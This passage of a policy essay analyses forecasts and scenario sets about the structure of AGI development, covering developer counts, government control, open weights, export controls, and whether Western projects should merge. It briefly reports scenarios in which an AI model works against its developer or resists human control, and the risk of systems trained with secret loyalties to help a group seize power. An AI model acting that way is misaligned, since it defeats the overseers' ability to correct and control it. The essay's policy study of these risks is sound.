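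Forecasts of the number of developers are no easier to score. In June 2026, two of the six companies in the earlier table of lags were within five points of the top score on Epoch's index, and all six were within ten. A forecast of "few developers" would therefore be right with a five-point cut-off and wrong with a ten-point one. The count might also leave out systems kept for internal use.

The dimensions of structure also depend on timing. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AGI arrives early. If it does, the chance of few developers is 70%, because followers have little time to catch up. If it arrives late, the chance is 40%. The overall chance of few developers is

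0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.49.

If the chance of early arrival then rises to 60%, the overall chance becomes

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58.

The forecast of structure has moved by nine percentage points, although nobody has learned anything new about competition between developers.

Someone else might expect rising costs to drive companies out over time, and put the chance of few developers at 40% if AGI is early and 70% if it is late. Given the same news about timing, this person would lower the overall chance from 61% to 52%. So two people can read the same report of faster progress and revise their forecasts of structure in opposite directions.

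Government control adds another layer. IAPS participants thought a government might not act quickly enough if progress was fast, while a field with few developers gives it more reason to intervene. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of government control is as follows:

| | Few developers | Many developers |
|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | 25% | 10% |
| Late arrival | 60% | 20% |

With the original 30% chance of early arrival, the overall chance of government control is about 31%. If early arrival becomes 60% likely, the chance of government control falls to about 27%, even though there are now more likely to be few developers.

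Multiplying separate forecasts together would also be a mistake. For example, 49% for few developers times 31% for government control gives 15% for both. The correct answer using the table's figures is 22%, because governments are more likely to take control when there are few developers.

The coarse division of structure described at the start has five dimensions and 216 combinations. The dimensions are not independent, so a complete forecast needs up to 215 probabilities, or 431 if it also separates early from late arrival. If they were independent, ten would be enough. The public questions provide only a handful of probabilities, nearly all of them about one dimension at a time.

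### How forecasts change what they predict

People act on forecasts, and this can change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for joint planning, and companies that fell behind it expected to lose customers. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of early AGI may work the same way by attracting money and staff.

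Forecasts of structure can bring about the future they describe or prevent it. IAPS warns that overconfident claims about a coming US government project could lead other countries to start their own. A forecast that one company will dominate might prevent that outcome by prompting investors to fund its rivals or regulators to restrain it. The forecast would then be scored as wrong, even though it had worked as a warning.

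Forecasters also react to one another. When Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, Manifold traders' estimate of the chance of a government takeover of OpenAI rose by 15 percentage points. Traders had read a forecast of a government project and changed their own, though the government had done nothing new. People who make AGI forecasts and people who work at AI companies often know each other, as Sarma and colleagues point out, so many of them may make the same mistake.

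### Does uncertainty help those who promote AGI?

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that uncertainty about AGI helps its promoters raise money and gain influence. Ordinary hype about a technology is short-lived and often ends in disappointment. In "deep hype", promoters promise that the technology will transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future. This is nearly impossible to check now, so investors can stay interested for much longer.

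Vague promises are also easier to keep making after a failure. A company that promises a particular drug has little left to sell if the drug doesn't work, but one that promises general intelligence can change its product, its definition of general intelligence or its target date. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capital firms profit from this flexibility, and that the resulting story makes regulation seem obsolete and private companies seem like the natural guardians of humanity's future.

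The criticism applies to some of the forecasts above. Anyone who asks which company will be first assumes that AGI is coming and that there is a race to win. A company seeking investment benefits from both assumptions. The Metaculus question on the first developer stays open until the end of 2075, so most people who answer it are unlikely to be proved wrong soon.

But a forecast can be useful to a company and still be true. *Deep Hype* is a theoretical paper that draws on statements and documents from leading industry figures. It plausibly explains how vagueness attracts investment, but its evidence can't show how much investment would disappear if the promises were precise. Some promises are already fairly precise. In March 2025, Anthropic predicted that powerful AI systems would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. People may disagree about which systems qualify, but they can assess the prediction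 without waiting decades.

### What conditional forecasts can do

A conditional forecast can be useful even to someone who doubts that AGI is coming. The IAPS estimate is a 34% chance that the government will lead the project if the specified system first appears in the United States by 2035. Two people can accept that estimate while disagreeing about how likely the condition is. Someone who gives the condition a 50% chance would put the chance that it is met and the government leads the project at 17%. A sceptic who gives it a 10% chance would put the combined chance at about 3%.

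Officials also need to know whether their actions would make a difference, which is why Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions. For the six-month delay discussed earlier, it would be useful to ask how far ahead the leading company will be in two years if the government orders the delay, and how far ahead it will be if the government doesn't.

Metaculus has tried something similar with timing. Fifteen forecasters estimated that AGI would arrive in May 2030 if three AI labs agreed to constrain their systems' capabilities before 2026, and in April 2028 if they did not. No such restraint happened, so Metaculus cancelled the first forecast, and the estimated two-year delay cannot be tested.

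Restraint might not have caused the difference between the two dates anyway. Companies may be more willing to hold back if progress is already slow. AGI would then arrive later in the futures with restraint, even if the restraint had no effect. Forecasters can reduce this problem by choosing a condition that has little to do with the state of the technology, such as a court ruling on a point of procedure.

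Questions that resolve sooner would at least let forecasters build a track record. Sarma and colleagues propose tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, and similar tournaments could cover structure. Forecasters could predict how many developers will be within five points of the top score on Epoch's index on a given date, or how many months the best open-weight model will trail the leading model. Poor results would be a reason to give a forecaster's views on the structure of AGI less weight, though good results would not prove that the forecaster can predict it.

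Some decisions need only a rough forecast. Suppose a policy does good if there are few developers and harm if there are many. By the rule used for the six-month delay, the policy is justified at both 49% and 58% if the possible harm is half as large as the possible good, and at neither if the harm is twice as large. The difference between the two forecasts would affect the decision only if the good and the harm were roughly equal.

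## How are scenarios of different AGI structures built, and what do they leave out?

A complete forecast of the structure of AGI would need hundreds of probabilities that nobody has. Scenario writers instead choose a few combinations of circumstances and describe each as a coherent story, usually without claiming to know how likely it is. Planners can then ask how their plans would do in each story. The choice of combinations matters a great deal because planners are less likely to prepare for a future that nobody has written down.

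### From 25 parameters to ten endings

In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of five scenarios that begin in 2025, each with two endings. The report gives an unusually full account of how they were made.

The Centre for Future Generations bases its method on morphological analysis, a technique the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s to search for new designs, such as types of jet engine. An analyst lists the things that can vary and the values each can take, writes out every combination, and removes those that make no sense.

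The team began with 25 parameters that could change an important decision, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign a treaty. It then looked for parameters that were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped a world recession because a recession would affect AI mainly through the developers' funding, and job losses because they depend largely on how well AI can work alone. Nine parameters remained, each with a yes-or-no definition:

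- Economically useful agents: AI can reliably carry out well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paid jobs.
- Automated AI research: AI can make the whole research process at least three times faster, whether or not anyone uses it to do so.
- Guardrails against misuse: safeguards on closed models and biological design tools prevent misuse that causes more than a million deaths, does more than $100 billion of damage, or shifts election results by more than 3%.
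- Scalable alignment: developers know how to make AI share their goals even when humans can no longer judge its work.
- Narrow American lead: the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- Clear front-runner: one developer, whether a company, a government or a consortium, is at least a year ahead of its competitors.
- Powerful open-weight models: anyone can download at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations.
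- Escalating rivalry: the American and Chinese governments have both launched big projects to gain a decisive advantage, for example by investing over $10 billion or nationalising companies.
- Multilateral safety agreement: at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, restrict the development of models above a set threshold.

Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team looked for pairs and triplets of answers that did not belong together. This is much quicker than judging each combination individually, because rejecting one pair removes 128 combinations and rejecting one triplet removes 64.

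The team published four such exclusions, which together leave 210 combinations. It grouped these into ten main narratives by asking whether changing one parameter would alter the choices facing policymakers. For example, if open weights made little difference to a story about conflict between the United States and China, the team did not write a separate version with them.

Twenty outside experts then commented on the drafts. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some feedback suggested a lasting standoff, so the published *Arms Race* scenario includes both endings. The other scenarios are *Plateau*, *Big AI*, *Diplomacy* and *Take-off*. After competitive open-weight models appeared in China, the team gave *Take-off* an ending with developers in more countries.

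The exclusions removed about three in five of the 512 combinations, and the Centre for Future Generations used judgement to reduce the remaining 210 to ten. The result was therefore less mechanical than starting from 512 combinations makes it look. The Centre is open about this and does not claim that others could repeat the process exactly.

### What the definitions and exclusions hide

Yes-or-no answers leave out a lot of information, such as the size of a lead. In June 2026 Anthropic was about a month and a half behind OpenAI on Epoch's index, so the answer to whether there was a clear front-runner was no. The answer would still be no if OpenAI were six months ahead, although automated research could make a lead that long decisive.

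The threshold for open weights has a different problem, because it measures how much computing a model used rather than how far it trails the best closed model. The Centre for Future Generations cites a projection that training runs of up to 10²⁹ operations will probably be feasible by 2030. An open model just above the threshold would then count as powerful even if the best closed model had used 100 times as much computing. The threshold could also miss a powerful open model. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁷ operations in two years, using only about 1.1 × 10²⁶. Publishing that model's weights would not change the answer from no to yes.

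One exclusion removes futures in which AI research is not automated and alignment is unsolved. The team's reason is that alignment matters less while AI is less capable. Taken literally, the rule would have excluded the world of July 2025. The set still includes *Plateau*, in which progress hits technical limits, so the team probably meant that alignment didn't need to vary in these futures.

Another exclusion removes futures with a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no multilateral agreement. The methodology defines a narrow lead as under a year in its list of parameters, but as at least a year in its explanation of the exclusion. The rule makes sense only with the shorter lead, because an American developer a year ahead of everyone is also a year ahead of China, so its lead would not be narrow. But if the front-runner were Chinese, the leading American developer would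 be behind it, which also counts as a lead of under a year. The rule therefore excludes futures with a Chinese front-runner and no agreement.

The team also ruled out an escalating rivalry without automated research, because it expected governments to make AI a national security priority only once AI was speeding up its own development. But governments may act earlier because of what they expect or fear. In the late 1950s many American politicians wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and this belief helped to justify a large American build-up. Forecasters on Metaculus also expect a government to launch a major AGI project more than two years before the first general AI system exists.

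### The missing future with harmless open weights

The remaining exclusion matters most for policy on access. The Centre for Future Generations thinks open models could plausibly become as capable as closed ones, but it left out futures in which this happens without large-scale misuse. It did so because futures with misuse matter more to policymakers and it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. It says the omitted combination is not unlikely.

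Suppose there are 100 possible futures with powerful open models, and large-scale misuse happens in 20 of them. If the scenario set leaves out the other 80, misuse happens in every future that remains, and a reader who skips the methodology could easily conclude that powerful open weights lead to disaster. A government that tested a ban on open weights against this set would see what the ban prevents in the 20 futures, but not that in the other 80 it would raise prices and strengthen the largest companies without improving safety.

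The printed rule adds to the confusion because its wording excludes powerful open weights without misuse, while its formula excludes powerful open weights with inadequate guardrails, which is nearly the reverse. The guardrails parameter also refers to closed models, so it does not directly measure whether anyone misuses an open one.

In the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the *Plateau* scenario has two endings that differ sharply in what developers publish. In one, "A bright winter", companies release older or smaller models, which keep prices low and help communities build tools in their own languages. Cybercrime rises, but large companies and essential services can defend themselves.

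In "Decentralised mayhem", the company OmniAI publishes a model that rivals the leader's breakthrough of four months earlier. OmniAI withholds the software that makes the model a reliable agent and adds safeguards against harmful retraining. Enthusiasts soon write their own software, and within months a research group removes the safeguards. Ransomware then cripples retailers and local governments, and the United States, the European Union and China ban publishing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

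The Centre's own conclusions are more balanced than these two endings. It says that open models support innovation and prevent concentration of power but need strong defences against misuse. A scenario with powerful open models in a well-defended society would show whether that could work, but the selection rule excludes it.

### Do other scenario sets fill the gaps?

The British government's scenarios also pair openness with danger. The Government Office for Science built its original set in 2023 from five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. Consistency checks left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the new set, the office's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. That allows 15,625 combinations,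 and the report again describes five.

*Open Frontier* is the only scenario with the top score for distribution, which means that many companies and countries compete and open models are about as good as closed ones. It scores 2 out of 5 for security, with frequent cyberattacks and occasional rogue systems. But the scenario also includes conflict in East Asia and poor international cooperation, so a reader cannot tell how much of these security problems comes from openness.

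*Open Frontier* also has the lowest score for capability. In the scenarios where AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, access is more limited. *Augmented Growth* scores 3 for distribution. *Transformation Economy* scores 1, with two American companies controlling nearly the whole market and open models about 18 months behind. In *Take-Off*, the most advanced scenario, the United States controls access to the leading systems. Officials therefore have no scenario for testing a policy against AGI that anyone can download.

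The distribution score also combines several factors that can change independently: the number of developers, how long their advantages last, what AI costs and how open models compare with closed ones. Ten companies could be equally advanced and all keep their models closed, or one company could be far ahead and publish everything. Both situations might get a middling score, although a government would need very different policies for them.

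RAND's scenarios cover some futures that the other sets leave out. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) combines two levels of centralisation with four geopolitical outcomes. The researchers reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers.

| Outcome | Several developers race closely | One developer leads |
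|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing (a war) |

*Authoritarian Advantage* is about Chinese dominance, which the Centre's rule on front-runners would exclude unless there was an agreement. In *The Wild Frontier*, AGI becomes cheap, chips are widely available, and powerful models spread through publication or theft. The British set has no scenario like this, in which AI is both highly capable and open, though this one also turns out badly.

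All four outcomes in Pavel and colleagues' grid appear under both levels of centralisation, so the grid does not establish their claim that centralisation is a crucial determinant of the outcome. Much of the outcome depends on other assumptions. The United States gains in *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*, where AGI favours neither attack nor defence and the government lets it spread among allies. It also gains in *The New '90s*, where AGI favours attack and the government takes direct control. A planner would need to know the balance between attack and defence as well as the number of developers.

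"Several developers" is also a broad category. In *Cold War 2* the United States and China dominate because AGI remains expensive, whereas in *The Wild Frontier* corporations, criminals and political radicals may all have it. A treaty between two governments might work in *Cold War 2* but would do little in *The Wild Frontier*.

The grid is also written from an American point of view. Pavel and colleagues considered an outcome in which the United States and its adversaries both gain power over the rest of the world, but merged it into the first two outcomes because one side would often gain more. For a country such as Brazil or Kenya, that outcome might be the most important.

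In the OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They find the evidence too weak to rule out any of them. The scenarios are not distinguished by structure, so a planner could combine them with different structures but would have to supply those structures.

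Their paper also shows how quickly scenarios can become outdated. It uses information up to October 2025, and its slowest scenario keeps AI at roughly its October 2025 level until 2030. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the top score on Epoch's index rose by about 11 points. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than that scenario assumes.

The table compares the sets by the five dimensions of structure, and includes *AI 2027*, a single story about how AGI might arrive.

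| Scenarios | Number of developers | Size of the lead | Control | Access | One system or many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Concentrated or spread out | Above or below one year | Varies through state projects and a treaty | Powerful open weights or none | Not a parameter |
| RAND | One leader or several | Varies between stories | Varies between stories | Varies between stories | Not an axis |
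| Government Office for Science | Part of one distribution score | Part of the same score | Varies little; mostly companies under government influence | Part of the same score | Many agents working together |
| OECD | Not an axis | Not an axis | Not an axis | Not an axis | Not an axis |
| *AI 2027* | One American leader and one main Chinese rival | Changes during the story | A company, with growing government involvement | Best models kept internal | Many copies of one model |

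None of these scenario sets treats whether AGI is one system or many as a separate question. This is a large gap, because a patchwork of specialised agents from different companies would need different safeguards from a single model.

### What a single story can add

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and Lifland published with three co-authors in April 2025, takes the opposite approach. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, almost month by month. The story has two endings, and which one happens depends on whether OpenBrain slows down after finding signs that its newest model is working against the company.

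A detailed story can show how one part of the structure changes another. OpenBrain's models are best at AI research, so the company uses them internally, and the public falls further behind in knowing what AI can do. China steals one of the models, which shortens OpenBrain's lead. The government responds by getting more involved, and 50 officials join 200 OpenBrain researchers in a closed group that knows about the most advanced work. Scenarios that describe only the world of 2030 can miss this sequence.

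Writing at this level of detail also forces authors to check whether their numbers fit together. At one point in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has twice as much computing power as DeepCent, and the other American companies together have five times as much as DeepCent, or two and a half times as much as OpenBrain. The story assumes that these companies don't merge or share their research. If they had, it might have had a different leader. Readers can find and question that assumption because *AI 2027* gives the figures.

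But the story is still only one path. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that its authors' median date for AGI was somewhat later than the date in the story, which was closer to their mode, the single most likely date. A median and a mode can differ by years. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, and 10% in each of the next few years. The most likely year is 2027, but the total chance that AGI has arrived does not pass 50% until 2030.

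*AI 2027* expresses hope that the events it describes do not happen, and it invites other people to write alternatives. A planner who used only *AI 2027* would have no scenario in which the leading systems are open or several American companies stay level with one another.

### Do vivid stories mislead?

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to believe but less likely to be true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. They asked another group to estimate the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, and that group gave a higher figure. The two events together cannot be more likely than the break alone, because every future with both events also includes a break.

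*AI 2027* contains many specific details, including the kind of contract the Defense Department uses to pay for its work with OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the authors chose this arrangement to be concrete and were "not at all confident" it was the most likely one. If a story has ten details, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%.

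The objection is weaker if readers use the story to learn about causes. For example, OpenBrain could be paid in some other way and still keep its best model internal. But readers may remember the date, the company and the theft together, and judge how likely the whole story is by how real it felt. Several contrasting stories may reduce this effect by giving readers more than one future to picture, though each story can still seem more probable than it is.

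### The probabilities readers supply

The Centre for Future Generations considered giving its scenarios likelihoods but decided not to, because it wanted readers to take each possibility seriously. The British and OECD scenarios don't have likelihoods either. Pavel and colleagues chose scenarios for their impact, including some improbable ones. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

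Readers may assume that every scenario is equally likely. For RAND's eight scenarios, that would mean a one-in-four chance that AGI development halts and a one-in-two chance that a single developer leads. Neither figure has any basis, because the layout of the grid determines how many scenarios there are of each kind.

Scenario writers don't avoid probabilities completely either. Discarding a combination as implausible in effect gives it a probability close to zero. The Government Office for Science leaves likelihoods out of its scope, yet its key findings say that the market for frontier AI is expected to remain highly concentrated. This forecast suggests that *Open Frontier* is less likely than some of the other scenarios. Marking such judgements clearly, even without numbers, would help readers.

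### Who chooses the axes?

The choice of axes is harder to defend, because it can settle a disputed question before any scenario is written. The Centre for Future Generations dropped "decisive strategic advantage" from its list of parameters because it thought superintelligence would probably lead to one. But one of the main disagreements about the structure of AGI is whether a leader can turn better AI into dominance before its rivals respond. Without that parameter, the method no longer requires a scenario in which someone builds superintelligence and fails to dominate.

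It also dropped the security of AI companies, treating it as an upstream cause that acts through open models and competition between developers. This is a reasonable way to limit the number of combinations. But a government can improve security directly, while it can only influence the size of a lead, so a list built around policy choices might have kept security and dropped the lead.

Agreement between the sets of scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the same people worked on them and may have overlooked the same things. The Centre's expert group included Kokotajlo and Lifland from *AI 2027* and Jeff Alstott from RAND, whom Pavel and colleagues thank for his support. Hobbs and Docherty, who worked on the OECD paper, also contributed to the Centre's study. The Centre also used *AI 2027*'s estimates of computing power as upper limits for its own.

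### Testing a plan against scenarios

The usual defence is that scenarios are for testing plans, so they do not have to predict anything. The Government Office for Science leaves new British policies out of its scenarios so that departments can add one and see what happens. Officials can do this on paper or act the scenario out in an exercise.

The proposal to delay a leading company's next model by six months shows how such a test works. In *The New '90s*, foreign developers are more than a year behind, so the United States would keep its lead despite the delay. In *Transformation Economy*, two American companies lead, and the government would have to delay both to avoid favouring the other. In *Open Frontier*, delaying one company would achieve little. The official learns, without estimating any probabilities, that the plan depends on how many developers are in the lead and whether the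 order covers all of them.

This answers much of the complaint that the scenarios lack probabilities, but not the complaint that they leave out some futures. Suppose a department's safety plan relies on developers being able to switch off a dangerous model. Officials who tested the plan against *Take-Off* would find one weakness, because the AI systems in that scenario resist human control. But they would not learn that developers cannot switch off copies other people have downloaded, because the leading systems are never open in the British scenarios with highly capable AI.

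Departments can fill some of these gaps by developing their own versions of the scenarios, which the Government Office for Science encourages. For example, they could change *Augmented Growth* so that anyone can download the leading model, keep everything else the same, and see which of their policies still work.

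## Which policies depend on the structure, and which do not?

Some policies make sense in only one or two possible futures, while others are worth their cost in nearly all of them. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who used to build AI systems for the US government, have proposed a simple way to tell them apart. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ask three questions and work out what the United States should do under each set of answers:

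- Will AI become superintelligent, meaning that it far outpaces people and can keep improving itself, or will progress reach a plateau for a long time?
- Can rivals copy a breakthrough quickly, or is catching up slow and expensive?
- Is China racing to build the most capable systems, or is it concentrating on adopting AI and imitating American advances?

With two answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds.

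| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main task for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Get there first and protect the lead |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Use an unrivalled lead responsibly |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Withstand attacks by others who have it |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build defences |
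| 5 | Plateau | Hard | Racing | Keep up a long race in research and adoption |
| 6 | Plateau | Hard | Not racing | Turn a comfortable lead into safety and prosperity |
| 7 | Plateau | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad before Chinese ones |
| 8 | Plateau | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the usual choice |

The answers affect one another. Beijing will decide whether to race partly by judging how fast AI is improving and how hard it is to catch up. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost immediately if the United States reaches superintelligence, so World 2 could soon become World 1. American policy also changes the answers, because export controls make catching up harder.

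The three questions leave out much of the structure of the field. In World 1, for example, the American lead could belong to one company or five, and either the companies or the government could control it.

### Three policies in different worlds

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. In World 1, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten these export controls as far as the government can enforce them, because a rival without chips has no easy way to catch up. In World 3, the value of the controls depends on why catching up is easy. If China makes comparable chips, the controls achieve almost nothing. If it steals models, distills them or learns the leader's methods, the controls can still slow it down. They also limit how much China can use a copied model, since a country with five times as many chips can run five times as many copies.

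In World 7 the controls bring less benefit and could even hinder the spread of American systems abroad.

China had not replaced American chips by the end of 2025. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that Huawei produced about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, while Chinese companies had imported roughly a million American ones the year before.

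People who agree that the American lead has shrunk disagree about whether the controls have worked. Anthropic calls them incredibly successful and thinks Chinese developers have stayed close through talent, loopholes and large-scale distillation. The Cipher Brief says the controls are losing their effect as more competitors replicate each other's advances. A gap of a few months fits both accounts, and choosing between them would require knowing how large the gap would be without the controls. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer because it competes with Chinese developers.

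In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, then its second most powerful chip, to approved customers in China. Allowing these sales makes sense if AI is heading for a plateau and countries are mainly competing over whose technology the world uses, but in World 1 it would reduce the US lead.

A national crash programme is useful in fewer worlds than export controls are. Sullivan and Feldman would consider one in World 1, with public money, military-style secrecy and perhaps new legal powers. In World 2, the United States could reach superintelligence at a more measured pace. In World 3, rivals would soon copy whatever a national champion built. The four plateau worlds have no decisive endpoint to race towards.

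The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argued in 2024 that AGI required an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Vandenbroeck argues that Washington should instead invest in practical development and rapid adoption.

A crash programme is the right choice only if all three questions are answered in its favour. If each of those answers has an even chance and they are independent, the probability of World 1 is one in eight. Sullivan and Feldman still want the government to have a plan ready, because the United States has so much to lose in that world. Writing a plan takes few resources, whereas starting the programme could persuade China to race, creating the conditions the programme was meant for.

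Resilience is the ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents. Spending on it matters most in World 3, where the government cannot keep superintelligence away from hostile states or criminals and has to strengthen computer networks, infrastructure and defences against disease. It is also useful in the other worlds. In World 4, the United States could use its brief lead to improve its own and its allies' defences, and if AI progress plateaus, people could still misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

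Resilience would help least if a hostile state had a superintelligence that could overwhelm anything its rivals had built. But faster vaccine production and software repair would still protect people from natural epidemics and ordinary criminals, even if no such state ever attacked.

### One Western project or several?

In World 1, the US government would have to choose between merging its developers and letting them compete. Merging them would make the work easier to guard, but competing laboratories could try more approaches at once. Forethought compares the two options by their effects on racing, information security and the concentration of power.

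A merger would reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can also race each other and regulation could slow down separate companies. Competition has some safety benefits because rivals examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible.

The effect of a merger on the race with China is unclear. Pooling chips could lengthen the United States' lead, giving it more time to pause when its systems became dangerous. But a merged project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own developers or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and pooled chips would add four months. If bureaucracy reduces the lead by two months and China's response reduces it by another three, the merger shortens the lead to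 five months.

A longer lead helps safety only if the project uses it to slow down. If the government justified the merger as necessary to beat China, the merged project might find it politically harder to pause than separate companies would.

Forethought is also unsure about information security. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and better access to government protection, but it would be a more attractive target. Suppose five separate projects each have a 5% chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is about 23%, so a single project would be safer as long as its own chance of theft was below that.

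China has the means and the motive to try much harder to steal model weights if there is only a single project, but most criminals do not. Forethought therefore thinks centralising development is more likely to keep weights from criminals and weaker states than from China.

A merger would also clearly concentrate power. Without Western competitors, a single project would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. The project would also be closer to the president. A small group could more easily train the systems to have secret loyalties, so that they appeared to serve the public but obeyed the group in a crisis, and then use them to seize power.

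Good design could reduce this danger. For example, the project could train and test the models while private companies adapted and sold them. But a government can abandon such an arrangement once the project is powerful, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive.

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising is probably harmful. It expects centralising to intensify the race with China, and thinks regulation could handle much of the racing between Western companies. So it sees concentration of power as the main effect of centralising. This conclusion depends partly on its estimate that the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who thought the chance was much higher might accept a greater risk of tyranny in return for even a small improvement in safety.

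The case for centralising is strongest if one stolen model could do irreparable harm, the government can properly secure one project but not five, regulation of competing companies will be too weak or too late, and China lacks the chips to speed up. A merged project would then be harder to steal from and further ahead of China. Its leaders could also stop it with one decision, whereas five companies would have to agree on a pause and trust one another to keep it.

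Forethought accepts that each of these conditions might hold. The case for a merger is strongest in World 1 and weak wherever rivals can catch up without stealing anything. A merger is also hard to reverse, because the staff, chips and legal powers would all be in one place, while a government that keeps several developers can still merge them later. But if it waits, a leading company might become too powerful to merge against its will.

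Forethought thinks that getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than which one is chosen. An accountable single project may be safer than several badly regulated companies, and well-regulated companies are certainly safer than an unaccountable single project.

### Limiting access or building resilience?

Governments can try to keep advanced AI in few hands, or prepare for a world in which many people have it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), argues for limiting access. It proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one state aggressively pursued sole dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by cyberattack and, as a last resort, by striking its data centres. Governments would also try to keep the most dangerous systems away from terrorists and criminals, mainly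 by controlling chips and protecting model weights.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the economy over decades because organisations adapt slowly. They argue that governments cannot enforce limits for long, because capable models are getting cheaper to build, and that trying to would leave everyone dependent on a few companies, whose mistakes would affect everyone at once.

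Narayanan and Kapoor would put more of the defences where attacks happen. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether a marketer or a fraudster will send it, but an email service that detects fraud can block the message whichever model wrote it.

Much of this dispute is about the number of actors. Deterrence by sabotage suits a world with a few powerful states, each with large data centres that the others can find and damage. If ten states had comparable projects, each would have to watch nine rivals, and a false alarm about any of them could start a conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many developers and users, and doubt that any one could suddenly become dominant. Their approach is weakest if a single misuse could kill millions of people before anyone had time to respond.

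Some strategists at RAND want states to rely on resilience as well. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that a rival's breakthrough would be less frightening and an attack less rewarding. It draws on the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could survive a first strike made striking first less tempting. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

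These proposals conflict with deterrence by sabotage. A country that hardens its data centres against attack is safer from a surprise strike, but its rivals lose the means to stop it from seizing a decisive advantage. A government has to weigh the risk of an accidental war against the risk of a rival that nobody can stop.

Limits and resilience work well together against misuse by criminals. A developer can let defenders use a restricted model to find and repair flaws before open-weight models catch up in hacking, which AISI estimates takes about four to seven months. Organisations that take longer than that to replace old equipment need other protection.

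### How do the choices change as AGI gets closer?

The right policy can also change as one country pulls ahead or another catches up. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, Jacob Stokes divides the competition between the United States and China into four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, one has it, and both have it.

While both countries are still pursuing AGI, the United States has to divide its resources between long-term research and systems it can use now, and CNAS recommends balancing the two. Diplomatic channels are probably also easiest to set up during this period, because neither side would have to give up an advantage it already holds.

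If China were about to reach AGI, the United States would have to decide whether to stop it. CNAS recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. Stokes has suggested that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, such as espionage or strikes on Chinese data centres. If the United States were about to reach AGI, it would have to protect its own data centres and convince China that it had no need to attack them.

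Once one country has AGI, its rival has to decide how urgently to catch up. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. But AGI would bring dominance only if its owner found valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and used it for them.

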